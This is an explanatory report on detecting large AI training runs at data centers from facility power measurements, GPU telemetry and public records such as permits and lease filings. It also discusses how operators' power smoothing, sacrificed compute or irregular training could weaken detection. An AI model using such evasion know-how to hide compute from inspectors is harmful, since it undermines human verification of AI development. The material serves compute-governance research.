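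| Average share of servers in use | Peak power / average power, training and fine-tuning | Peak power / average power, inference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

Vercellino and colleagues note that the ratio was 9% lower for inference on average. Nearly all of that difference comes from the facilities that used only 20% of their servers. At busier sites the two ratios are almost the same, so an observer with only hourly readings could easily confuse the two kinds of site.

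Power use at the simulated training facility also followed a daily cycle, because researchers submitted more jobs after 8 a.m. But the facility ran thousands of small jobs a day, and a single months-long run on most of a site's accelerators should draw much steadier power. The inference facility's peak power was furthest above its average at 40% use. The gap was smaller at busier sites, where more of the servers were already at their limit. Each server's power leveled off near 2.8 kW at about 25 requests per second.

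Batch inference, which is work that no user is waiting for, such as summarizing a large collection of documents overnight, further reduces the daily contrast. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a server with four H100s again reached about 2.8 kW once it had about 325 prompts to process at once. If an operator filled quiet hours with such work, the site would resemble a training run in hourly readings, but not in readings taken several times a second, because the copies would still not be in step with one another.

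### Reinforcement learning

None of these measurements covers reinforcement learning, so its effect on a site's power use has to be inferred from how it works. Synchronous reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts and updating the model, so the regular training cycle should appear only during the updates.

For longer reasoning, Gholipour and colleagues measured generation at 58% of a round. In a ten-minute round, that leaves at most 4.2 minutes in which the training cycle could appear. If generation takes 90%, at most one minute remains. Power may also sag toward the end of generation, when some accelerators are idle. The result would be a slow cycle that repeats with every round. Public inference would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern for weeks, but a recurring batch job might.

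Some developers run generation and updating at the same time on separate accelerators. The training cycle then continues throughout the run, but it affects only part of the site's power. If the updating accelerators draw 40% of the site's power and their draw drops by 30% in each step, the site's total drops by 12%.

The lack of a training cycle is therefore better evidence against a large synchronous run of ordinary training than against reinforcement learning. The timing of the readings also matters, since a few minutes of data could fall entirely within a generation phase.

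### What grid operators have recorded

The strongest official evidence comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids. As Liu and colleagues recount, NERC reported measurements of a 50 MW block within a 200 MW AI training site. At its fastest, the block's power changed at a rate of 1.9 times its rated value per second, for about a quarter of a second:

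1.9 × 0.25 × 50 MW ≈ 24 MW

Nearly half of the block's power thus appeared or disappeared in less time than a typical training step, which confirms that fast changes inside a real training site are large enough to concern a grid operator. But this was the steepest change recorded there, and it doesn't show how regularly such changes occurred.

In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about large computing loads. The *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) explains that NERC had observed sudden reductions in load and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds". A presentation by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, published by CIGRE USNC (2025), lists an oscillation from a computing load in Texas and the one that Dominion Energy traced to a data center campus in Virginia. These brief accounts do not establish that training was the cause.

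The Virginia case is a reason for caution. Grid sensors recorded that oscillation over several months in 2022 and 2023, at 14.7 to 14.8 cycles per second, which is far too fast to be an ordinary step cadence. The ripple that can accompany training falls in this range, but the electronics that convert power for the servers can also oscillate at such rates, and Mughees and colleagues discuss the case in that context.

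Sudden losses of load are even easier to misread. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that on July 22, 2026, a transmission line fault led many data centers in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power, removing roughly 3,000 MW from the grid. A similar event in July 2024 involved about 1,500 MW. The equipment was protecting itself from a voltage disturbance and would have done so whatever the servers were computing. An analyst who saw one site's power draw suddenly drop at such a moment might wrongly conclude that a training run had stopped.

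### Which meters can register a one-second cycle

To follow a regular cycle, a meter has to record at least two readings per cycle. Most equipment that utilities already have records less often than that.

| Instrument | Typical record | Can it register a one-second cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | Total energy every 15 to 60 minutes | No, because the swings average out |
| Grid control system | One reading every 2 to 10 seconds | Not reliably |
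| Synchrophasor, a fast grid sensor | 30 to 60 readings per second | Yes |
| Fault recorder | Thousands of readings per second, often only during a disturbance | Yes, if it records for long enough |

Billing meters measure voltage and current much more often than they store a result, so the storage interval usually limits how much detail is available. Utilities have had little reason to keep more detailed records. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes.

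Readings taken every few seconds can be misleading. If a control system takes a reading exactly every two seconds and the training cycle lasts exactly one second, each reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the load looks constant. If the cycle lasts 1.1 seconds, each reading falls at a slightly different point, and the record shows a false 11-second cycle. The analyst would learn that the load was varying but would get the length of the cycle wrong.

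Synchrophasors are fast enough. They measure the size and timing of the voltage and current waves, and software can calculate power from those measurements. At 30 readings per second, they can detect oscillations of up to 15 cycles per second. The training cycle is well below that limit, but the Virginia oscillation is only just below it.

A sensor's location matters as much as its speed. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that a training job's power swings reach the grid connection because power use rises and falls together across all the racks. But a sensor at a substation may measure several customers at once. Dominion had to determine which of several campuses was causing the oscillation on its grid. A sensor on the line to a single site would avoid that problem.

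Such sensors should become more common near large data centers, because the measures in NERC's alert include dynamic fault recording devices, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). But the readings belong to the utilities and grid operators, so an outsider would need their cooperation to use them.

### Why operators smooth the swings

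Power supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, but power plants adjust slowly. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW per minute. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a training job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 to 7 MW within milliseconds.

Repeated swings in power use can do more harm than a single large one. Parts of a grid tend to oscillate at natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of these frequencies can make the oscillation grow. Choukse and colleagues describe natural frequencies of less than 1 cycle per second for oscillations between distant regions, 1 to 2.5 for those between neighboring generators, and 7 or more for those in turbine shafts. Training steps commonly repeat at rates in the first two ranges.

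The usual example of the danger is an oscillation of about 200 MW that began in Florida in January 2019 and spread through the eastern grid. Jensen and colleagues attribute it to a load and say it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Choukse and colleagues attribute it to an unstable generating unit and say it caused no serious disruption. If Choukse and colleagues are right, the event shows how far an oscillation can travel, but it is not an example of a large load damaging the grid.

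Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a data center's power use can change and how strongly it can fluctuate at particular frequencies. Binding rules may follow. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reported in March that NERC was moving to draft standards for large AI sites and hoped to approve them by the end of the year.

Operators have several ways to meet such limits:

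| Method | How it works | Effect on a one-second cycle at the grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Software gives the GPUs throwaway arithmetic when their power falls | Fills in much of each dip |
| Power floor | The GPU's own controls keep its power above a set minimum | Makes the dips shallower |
| Capacitors | Store and release energy for up to about 60 milliseconds | Little, though they reduce faster ripple |
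| Batteries | Charge when the racks need less power and discharge when they need more | Can remove most of it |

Running extra computation or keeping GPUs above a minimum power wastes energy. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, keeping GPUs at or above 90% of their rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. Their software for adding computation slowed training by less than 5%, but it had to check each GPU's activity about every millisecond. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company tested on real training jobs.

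Hardware smoothing has a different drawback, because the hardware wears out. Oracle says the smoothing features built into some NVIDIA racks last one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues call the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but add that experience with real training will give a better answer. If Oracle is right, operators have a good reason to smooth no more than their utility requires.

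### What smoothing leaves for an outside meter

A power floor reduces the power swings of the training cycle but does not eliminate them. On the NVIDIA GB200 hardware that Choukse and colleagues describe, the floor can be set no higher than 90% of a GPU's rated power, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so each GPU's power can still vary by 20% of its rating. The researchers point out that this would not satisfy a utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

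Batteries can do much more. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype for a 10 kW rack in which the power from the grid follows the rack's power only gradually. If the utility limits changes to a fraction β of full power per second, a regular fluctuation that repeats every P seconds keeps only this fraction of its original size:

1 / √(1 + (2π / (βP))²)

With a limit of 10% per second, a one-second cycle shrinks to 1.6% of its original size, so a 30 MW swing becomes about 0.5 MW. A fluctuation that repeats every 22 seconds shrinks to 33%. Equipment installed to protect the grid could nearly eliminate the cycle that analysts most often look for, while leaving slower changes measurable.

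The battery's position determines which meters can detect the power swings. With batteries in each rack, as in the prototype, every meter outside the rack records smoothed power. A single large battery at the site's substation smooths only the site's draw from the grid, so the swings still pass through the wiring between the racks and the battery. An inspector with a meter on that wiring could record a training cycle that the utility's meter could not.

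## Tests of detecting training from power measurements

A fast meter can record the step cadence, but someone still has to decide whether a record contains a training run. In 2026, three research groups published methods to automate that decision. Kimpson and colleagues used whole-facility power, which an inspector or a utility could measure from outside the building, but all their data was simulated. The other two groups used real measurements from individual GPUs, which require access to the servers.

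### Earlier classifiers

Researchers identified programs from their power use before large language models existed. Between 2015 and 2017, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a single sensor to record the power supplied to a rack of 36 servers running scientific programs. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, reported that their software identified three of the programs perfectly when each ran alone. It did much worse with programs whose power was nearly constant, and it mistook most other programs for a short sorting program, so only 17% of the recordings it labeled as the sorting program were labeled correctly. When the researchers added the power of other jobs to the recordings, false positives rose more than missed detections.

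Later work used readings from the GPUs themselves. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released records of 3,430 AI jobs, with seven readings from each GPU, including its power draw. From one minute of data, a standard classifier identified with 93% accuracy which of 26 types of neural network a job used. All the jobs were training runs, so this did not test whether software could tell training from inference.

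Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, doubted that such results would carry over to commercial data centers, where hardware and software vary much more. They added that even a 5% error rate might be too high if every false positive meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

### Simulating a data center's power

Kimpson and colleagues had no power records from a real AI facility, so they simulated them. For training, they used Ko and Zhu's model and added a slow drift in the pace of the training steps, because an overheated GPU or a congested network link can slow every step of a real run for tens of seconds to hours.

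If f₀ is the run's usual cadence, the cadence at step i is f₀ × gᵢ, where

gᵢ − 1 = 0.98 × (gᵢ₋₁ − 1) + εᵢ

and εᵢ is a small random change. Each step keeps 98% of the previous step's deviation from the usual cadence. The run therefore speeds up or slows down for around 50 steps at a time, but tends to return to normal.

In the simulated facility, one dominant training run has 90% of the peak computing power. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The comparison facility is the same except that inference replaces the dominant run. Because both facilities contain some training, the method has to detect the large run without flagging the small ones.

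The researchers deliberately made the simulated inference erratic. Its power fluctuates more than training power at the relevant frequencies, but without a regular cycle. They also modeled inference as a single system serving users, whereas the fluctuations of many separate copies would partly cancel out. Inference at a real site might therefore be easier to distinguish from training than in the simulation, although a real site could also have regular patterns that this random model lacks.

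### Following a drifting cycle

The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes, or 6,000 readings. The software first turns these into a spectrogram, a chart of how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency over time. To do this, it cuts the record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculates the strength of the fluctuation in 23 narrow frequency bins, which together cover 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. On the chart, a training run looks like a bright line that wanders slowly up and down, while inference looks like scattered speckles.

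The software then compares each bin with the rest of its frame:

L = ln(S / S_median)

where S is the strength in that bin and S_median is the median for the frame. A bin at the median scores 0, and one ten times as strong scores 2.3. Comparing bins only within a frame prevents a gradual change in the site's total power from looking like a training cycle.

Finally, the software looks for the best path through the chart, choosing one bin in each frame. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which researchers also use to follow faint signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data. The score of a record with N frames is

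V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where kⱼ is the bin the path occupies in frame j. The first sum adds up the brightness along the path. The second subtracts one point for every bin the path moves between frames. The score is therefore the average brightness along the best path, less a penalty for changing frequency. Without the penalty, the path could jump to the brightest speckle in every frame, and even random noise would get a high score.

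For example, a line that is ten times as strong as the median and moves by one bin in every frame scores about 2.3 − 1, or 1.3. One of the researchers' inference records scored 0.73, because even random speckles contain some path brighter than average. They set the threshold for reporting training at about 0.91.

There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the software doesn't have to try them all. It works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path that ends in each bin:

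B(k, j) = L(k, j) + max over k′ of [ B(k′, j − 1) − |k − k′| ]

Here B(k, j) is the total score of the best path that ends in bin k at frame j. A five-minute record needs only about 18,500 such comparisons, so an ordinary computer could easily analyze a meter's readings as they arrive.

### Detection rates

The researchers chose the threshold so that 1% of five-minute records from the comparison facility would exceed it. At that false-alarm rate, the method detected every training run when the typical drift in cadence was 0.4 steps per second or less. When the drift was 1.5 steps per second, far more than slow hardware would normally cause, it detected 96% of them.

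Tests that assume a fixed frequency did much worse. One looks for a single unusually strong frequency over the whole five minutes. It detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 steps per second and 23% with 0.4. For a run with one step per second, a drift of 0.1 is only 10%, and faulty hardware can slow real runs by more than that. Another test requires the cycle to keep a steady rhythm for all five minutes. It never detected more than 3% of runs, because the length of each step varies at random by about 10% even without drift.

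Each detection rate comes from 200 simulated records with the dominant run and 200 without it. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore means two of the 200 records without the run exceeded the threshold. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 3.6%.

The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each reading over no more than half a second. Averaging over τ seconds reduces a cycle that repeats f times per second to this fraction of its original size:

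|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging power readings over half a second leaves 64% of the amplitude of a one-second cycle, and averaging over a full second leaves none, because every reading covers one complete cycle. In the simulation, which included a range of cycle lengths, one-second averaging cut the detection rate to 32% even with 20 readings a second. Taking only one reading a second cut it to 33%.

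At two readings a second, a run with 1.3 steps per second appears in the readings as a false cycle of 0.7 per second, which the software detects instead. The minimum of two readings a second therefore depends on the simulated meter not filtering out false cycles. A meter that does filter them out would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of step rates.

Synchrophasors easily meet this requirement. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, report that grid operators already use them widely to detect oscillations of 0.1 to 2 cycles per second. This band includes the entire range that Kimpson and colleagues search.

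The main weakness of these results is that they are all simulated. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers can't confirm what real facilities look like without operators' private data. Ko and Zhu could compare their training model's output with real facilities only in general terms, and they made no such comparison for the inference model. The false-alarm rate depends directly on the inference model, so an inspector would have to set a new threshold using records from the actual site at times when it was known not to be training.

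### Combining a day of readings

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows:

288 × 0.01 ≈ 3 false alarms a day

If the windows were independent, a site that never trained a large model would have a 94% chance of at least one false alarm on any day, so an inspector who acted on single windows would soon accuse every site of training one.

An inspector could combine the windows by counting how many exceed the threshold. A training run that the method detects in 96% of windows would produce about 276 detections a day. At a site without a training run, ten or more detections would occur by chance on fewer than one day in a thousand, again assuming independent windows. But the inspector has to decide in advance how long to watch, because checking the count every hour and stopping as soon as it looked suspicious would produce more false alarms than intended.

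Kimpson and colleagues therefore prefer a test that allows an inspector to stop at any time. It compares each window's score V with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without the dominant run:

p = (1 + number of comparison scores at least as high as V) / 5,001

It then converts p into a measure of evidence:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A window with p = 0.25 gives e = 1, which is neutral. A less suspicious window with p = 0.5 gives about 0.7, and a more suspicious one with p = 0.01 gives 5. The test multiplies the values of e from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

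The formula ensures that e averages no more than 1 at a site without a large training run. The chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 at such a site is then at most one in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. The test's false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore applies to the whole period of observation instead of to each window. If a training run is obvious enough to score higher than all 5,000 comparison scores in every window, each window gives e ≈ 35, and two windows trigger the alarm because 35 × 35 is more than 1,000.

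In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, the test raised three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is consistent with the intended rate.

An operator can weaken the signal by sacrificing some computing, so the researchers also tried the test on runs that were deliberately hard to detect. In one set of 200 runs, the test detected 68% within an hour and all of them within six hours. In a harder set, it detected 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. Longer observation would not have helped much with the rest, because for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not grow on average.

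The 0.1% rate assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. That is reasonable for random noise, but not for equipment that switches on and off about once a second. If it makes one window look like training, it will probably do the same in the next 287, and the test will count all 288 as overwhelming evidence of training.

### Regular loads that are not training

Kimpson and colleagues tested for this problem by simulating five loads that produce regular cycles without training a model. They used three classifiers that drew on several features of the power record in addition to the Viterbi score. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they also wrongly labeled each of the five non-training loads as training at least 97% of the time.

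One of the five was a program unrelated to AI that alternated between heavy and light computation. Another was a power controller that switched up and down every 2.5 seconds. A third was inference in which users' requests arrived in regular bursts. A fourth carried out every calculation of a training step and then discarded the result, so the model never changed. Its power record was identical to that of real training, so no improvement in the software or the meter could separate the two.

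Accidental look-alikes matter more in practice than deliberate ones, because nobody has much reason to pay for training and throw away the result. The researchers measured an accidental one on a real A100 GPU, whose power management made its power draw cycle 0.31 to 0.45 times per second whenever its load was changing. This cycle should matter less at a large site because the controllers on separate GPUs are not in step. With 10,000 GPUs, their combined fluctuation would be only 100 times that of one GPU, compared with 10,000 times for a synchronized training cycle.

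Inference can also be regular. An operator processing a large batch of documents may repeat the same sequence of calculation and data transfer. Some operators dedicate a group of servers to reading prompts, and under steady demand those servers could settle into a cycle.

Electrical equipment can also cause power oscillations. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Dominion Energy traced a fast oscillation to a data center campus in Virginia, and the site's owner confirmed that it came from the input stage of backup power units. Equipment that oscillates more slowly could produce a cycle in the range an inspector would search.

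Gravitational-wave researchers, who have a similar problem, keep a list of the frequencies their own detectors produce and discard any signal that matches one. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector could keep such a list for each data center, but compiling it would require access to the site's equipment.

### A year of readings from a real data center

Dominion Energy has published something close to a real version of the simulated records. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes power swings of 10–15 MW that grid operators noticed in July 2025 after a transmission line went out of service. The operators first suspected that the outage had made the grid unstable. But synchrophasor records showed the same cycle before the outage, and the researchers traced it to a data center rated at 100 MW. The outage had redirected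 most of the site's power through one line, where the swings set off alarms.

The researchers then examined about a year of readings, going back to when the site was first connected in June 2024. They found several regular cycles, each of which persisted for days at a time:

| Cycles per second | When it appeared | Within the range Kimpson and colleagues search? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Mid-June to early September 2024 | Yes |
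| 0.4 | Nearly a year after connection | Yes |
| 0.2 | Most common over the year | No, although multiples such as 0.4 and 0.6 are |

The frequency of the slowest cycle changed continuously in December 2024 but was steady in 2025. The change in 2024 supports the decision to design a method that can follow a drifting cycle. The readings also show that a regular cycle can be strong enough to measure at a real data center's grid connection, which Kimpson and colleagues had to assume.

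But Mishra and colleagues did not identify what the computers were doing. The cycles could have come from training runs that lasted for days and used different settings, from some other repetitive job, or from the site's electrical equipment. A company with the best available instruments and a year of data could tell that the load was regular, but not what caused it. The researchers think asking customers is a valuable way to understand such behavior, but too slow to do for every data center.

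### Training without one strong cycle

Some training would not produce the signal that the method relies on. Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, would produce several weaker cycles instead of one strong one at a site with several groups of accelerators. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a run with very irregular steps, one of their three classifiers detected it every time, but the other two detected it only 59% and 47% of the time. All three classifiers still detected every training run when unrelated work made up half of the site's load.

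A single five-minute window can also miss reinforcement learning, because it may capture only the generation of attempts, but a day of readings should include some updates too. Very large jobs may have steps longer than about three seconds, which is slower than the range searched. An inspector could search for slower cycles, but would need frames much longer than 16 seconds, since Jensen and colleagues found cycles that last 22 seconds.

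Detecting a cycle in power use also does not show how large the training run is. If an agreement allowed fine-tuning or small training runs, these would produce cycles too. Total energy use would not show the run's size either, because the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation and how the chip is running. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation a site has done.

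### Measurements from individual GPUs

Readings taken closer to the chips contain more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models, each running inference and three forms of training, and 250 came from 25 conditions without AI, such as sorting data or leaving the GPU idle.

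The software first classifies a power recording as AI work or other work, and then classifies AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time, even for language models that were new to it. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The probe detects a different signal from the one in a facility's power. It can't register anything slower than 34 cycles per second, so it misses the one-second cycle, and a single GPU has no other GPUs to exchange gradients with anyway. The software relies mainly on the update of the model's parameters, when the GPU draws less power than during the preceding calculations because the work is limited by memory speed. The update is more direct evidence of training than a regular cycle, because inference doesn't include one.

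The signal is unlikely to reach a facility's meter intact. A GPU's power draw can change within microseconds, but its power supply smooths the change, so the load of a whole facility takes roughly 50 milliseconds to respond. A one-second cycle is easily slow enough to show at the meter, but much of the detail that Gargiulo and Kulp used would be lost.

Their inference recordings covered only reading prompts, not generating answers, which takes up most of the time in ordinary use. Prompt reading is arguably harder to distinguish from training, since it keeps a GPU busy in much the same way as the first part of a training step. Still, an inspector couldn't rely on the 97% figure at a working site without testing answer generation too. The researchers also had only one GPU, so they don't know how well their software would work on another GPU model, or on thousands of GPUs training together.

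Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range of hardware in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, once a second. Their data covers 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to servers with eight B200s. The runs included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific calculations.

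The software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of data at a time. It also worked well on types of GPU that were new to it. One reason is that training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

The false-positive rate was 3.06%. At a site with no training and the same mix of work as in the study, an inspector who checked 100,000 GPUs separately would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them as training in any given half-minute. The inspector could reduce this number by requiring many GPUs to show the pattern together for hours. As with the facility meter, that would help only if the errors were mostly random and did not come from one unusual job running on thousands of GPUs.

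A more serious problem is that the readings come from chips and software the operator controls, so an inspector could not trust them without GPUs designed to prevent anyone from altering the results. Kimpson and colleagues point out in their paper on the limits of power readings that these protections do not exist yet. This is less of a problem for a cloud provider monitoring its customers, since the provider controls the machines itself.

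### Who could take the readings

The three methods require very different kinds of access:

| Study | Instrument and position | Data | Main result | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the site's power supply, at least 2 readings a second | Simulated | At least 96% detection with 1% false alarms per five minutes | A utility, or an inspector with a meter |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on a GPU's power cables, 10 million readings a second | 930 recordings from one GPU | 97% accuracy | An inspector who can open the servers |
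| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from inside each GPU, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU | 98.2% accuracy | A cloud provider, or an inspector with tamper-resistant GPUs |

The 98.2% for on-chip readings and the 96% for a facility meter are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and different mixtures of work. The measurements from individual GPUs have a firmer basis because they come from real hardware, but they need access that a rival company or country is less likely to grant.

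A facility meter is the least intrusive of the three, and some treaty proposals would let an inspector install one, but it has to be on the site's own supply. A satellite operator or an analyst working from public records doesn't have this reading and couldn't easily replace it by measuring the grid from farther away. Mishra and colleagues followed the 10–15 MW swings outward from the data center and found that the power flow divided among several lines and transformers at the next large substation, with only a small fraction reaching each. The generators at the nearest power plant showed no relevant response. A much larger site might be detectable from farther away, but an observer there would also have to separate its cycle from those of every other large load on the same grid.

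## Who uses a site, and for what

Power measurements can't show which company's work is running at a site, and a large site can involve several companies: a developer that builds it, an owner of the chips, an operator that keeps them running, and a tenant. At Stargate Abilene, Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI is the tenant. Crusoe is also building an expansion in Abilene, but Epoch AI lists Microsoft as both its owner and its user. An analyst who assumed that OpenAI was the tenant there too would attribute Microsoft's capacity to OpenAI.

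### Permits, tax agreements and utility records

Data centers in the United States need local permits, and many local governments put the documents online. Owners normally need an air quality permit because backup diesel generators pollute the air. According to Epoch AI, the documents give the number and capacity of the generators, and applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the facility's owner. The documents can also help check an estimate of cooling, as at Omaha.

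Regulators collect this information to control pollution, and a generator's emissions don't depend on the computing workload. Applicants therefore have little reason to name the tenant or describe the computing. The owner may also appear under an unfamiliar name. For example, the draft fact sheet for Google's Omaha site is in the name of Westwood Solutions, so a search for Google could miss it.

Tax agreements have the same limitation. For Crusoe's Goodnight Data Center, Epoch AI drew on an agreement in which a local authority agreed to reduce the developer's taxes. Epoch AI's table of sites lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the site's user, but a different company sought the tax reduction.

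Utilities and grid operators know who has asked for power, how much and when. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* reported on December 1, 2026 that Colossus 2 had connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid and would add nearly a gigawatt of demand. This is good evidence of the site's size. But SpaceX, Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2, and the utility would supply the same power however they divided the site among themselves.

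| Document | What it can establish | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Generators or turbines, planned buildings, address, facility owner | Tenant and workload |
| Tax agreement | Developer and location | Who will use the chips |
| Utility or grid record | Size and timing of the load, sometimes the customer | Users who share the customer's connection |
| Securities filing | Major customers, payments, length of contracts | How customers divide each site |
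| Company announcement | Tenant, capacity, intended use | Later changes |

Some local governments publish no records online, rules differ between countries, and owners change their plans after they get a permit. Public opposition can add to the record. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes disputes over permits and pollution from the dozens of temporary gas turbines that power the company's expansion. To help establish how much power Colossus 1 could use, Epoch AI used a May 2025 disclosure by the electricity provider, a July 2025 turbine permit and an environmental group's appeal against that permit. These documents could not have revealed the site's change of tenant in 2026, which came months later and required no new turbines.

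### Unknown and shared users

Epoch AI flags some of its guesses about who uses a site. Its directory lists the user of Google Omaha as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The entry's only listed source is the draft air permit with details of the cooling towers, so the guess must rest on general knowledge of Google. It is reasonable, since DeepMind develops Google's leading models. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Anthropic rents some of Google's capacity, which DeepMind then cannot use. A building full of Google's chips could therefore be training or serving Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

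Epoch AI's table lists no user for other sites, including CoreWeave's in Denton, Texas, Oracle's in Batam, and DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia. DayOne Nusajaya is the fifth-largest site in the database, with 473 MW of IT power. A blank entry means only that Epoch AI had no name to list, so the tenant could be a leading AI developer.

Epoch AI lists more than one company for some sites. It lists OpenAI and Microsoft for both Fairwater sites, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 for a site called Lake Mariner, but doesn't give their shares. It acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building sometimes leaves it unsure who the users are and how much each one uses.

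A record of who uses a site also needs to include when they used it. The same table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in every row, including the one for September 2, 2024, about 20 months before Anthropic agreed to use the site. At that time, xAI was still building up the Memphis site for its own models. Epoch AI has evidently applied the current user to the whole history.

Analysts can also start from the tenant and look for its buildings. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) did this for Anthropic by mapping the company's computing commitments and the power plants behind them. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists commitments including up to 5 GW from Amazon, 5 GW from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and $50 billion of infrastructure with Fluidstack. Such a list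 gives a good idea of a tenant's total resources, but it mixes present use with plans. The Azure figure also doesn't identify a building, since Microsoft could provide the capacity from many places.

### The change of user at Colossus 1

xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis in April 2024. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, wrote that xAI had put up the largest AI training cluster there in 122 days. In September 2025 they still considered it the largest single cluster in full operation, leaving aside Google's training across several data centers. The company had reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs in February 2025. No ordinary inference job needs so many at once, so this is strong evidence that xAI had used the site for large-scale training.

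By May 2026, xAI was part of SpaceX. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, which would give it access to more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs within the month. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic started using the site on June 1.

SpaceX disclosed the terms on May 20 in the filing for its stock-market listing. An extract posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the agreements cover capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity increased. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Three years at the full rate would total $45 billion, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the figure slightly below that.

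SpaceX calls these contracts "Cloud Services Agreements". Anthropic pays to use computers that SpaceX still owns, so the deal need not change the property records or the name on the electricity account. An observer who checked only those would still think SpaceX was the user.

Later financial results are consistent with the deal having gone ahead. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX had $7.6 billion in AI revenue in the third quarter and attributed the growth partly to computing leases. At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion that quarter, about half of that revenue. But the revenue figure doesn't separate Colossus 1 from Colossus 2.

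There are two accounts of why SpaceX gave up the site. Musk posted that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because the company had already moved training to Colossus 2 (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Bloomberg attributed the decision to aging network equipment, a mixture of chip generations, and network delays when SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away (recounted in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

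Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* goes further and presents the mixture of chips as the reason SpaceX couldn't train its Grok models at the site. Mixed chips do slow synchronous training, but the loss at Colossus 1 would be modest. The site has about 200,000 H100s and H200s, which Epoch AI counts as equal in computing capacity, and 30,000 newer GPUs that are about 2.5 times as fast. If every chip had to run at the speed of an H100, the site would perform like 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of 17%. SpaceX could also have left the newer GPUs out of the training run.

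The old network equipment is a more plausible cause of the delays than distance, since NVIDIA did a training run between Chicago and Virginia. Colossus 1 had handled very large jobs by itself a year earlier, so the trouble may have been joining it to a still larger cluster. If so, it would still be suitable for training on its own.

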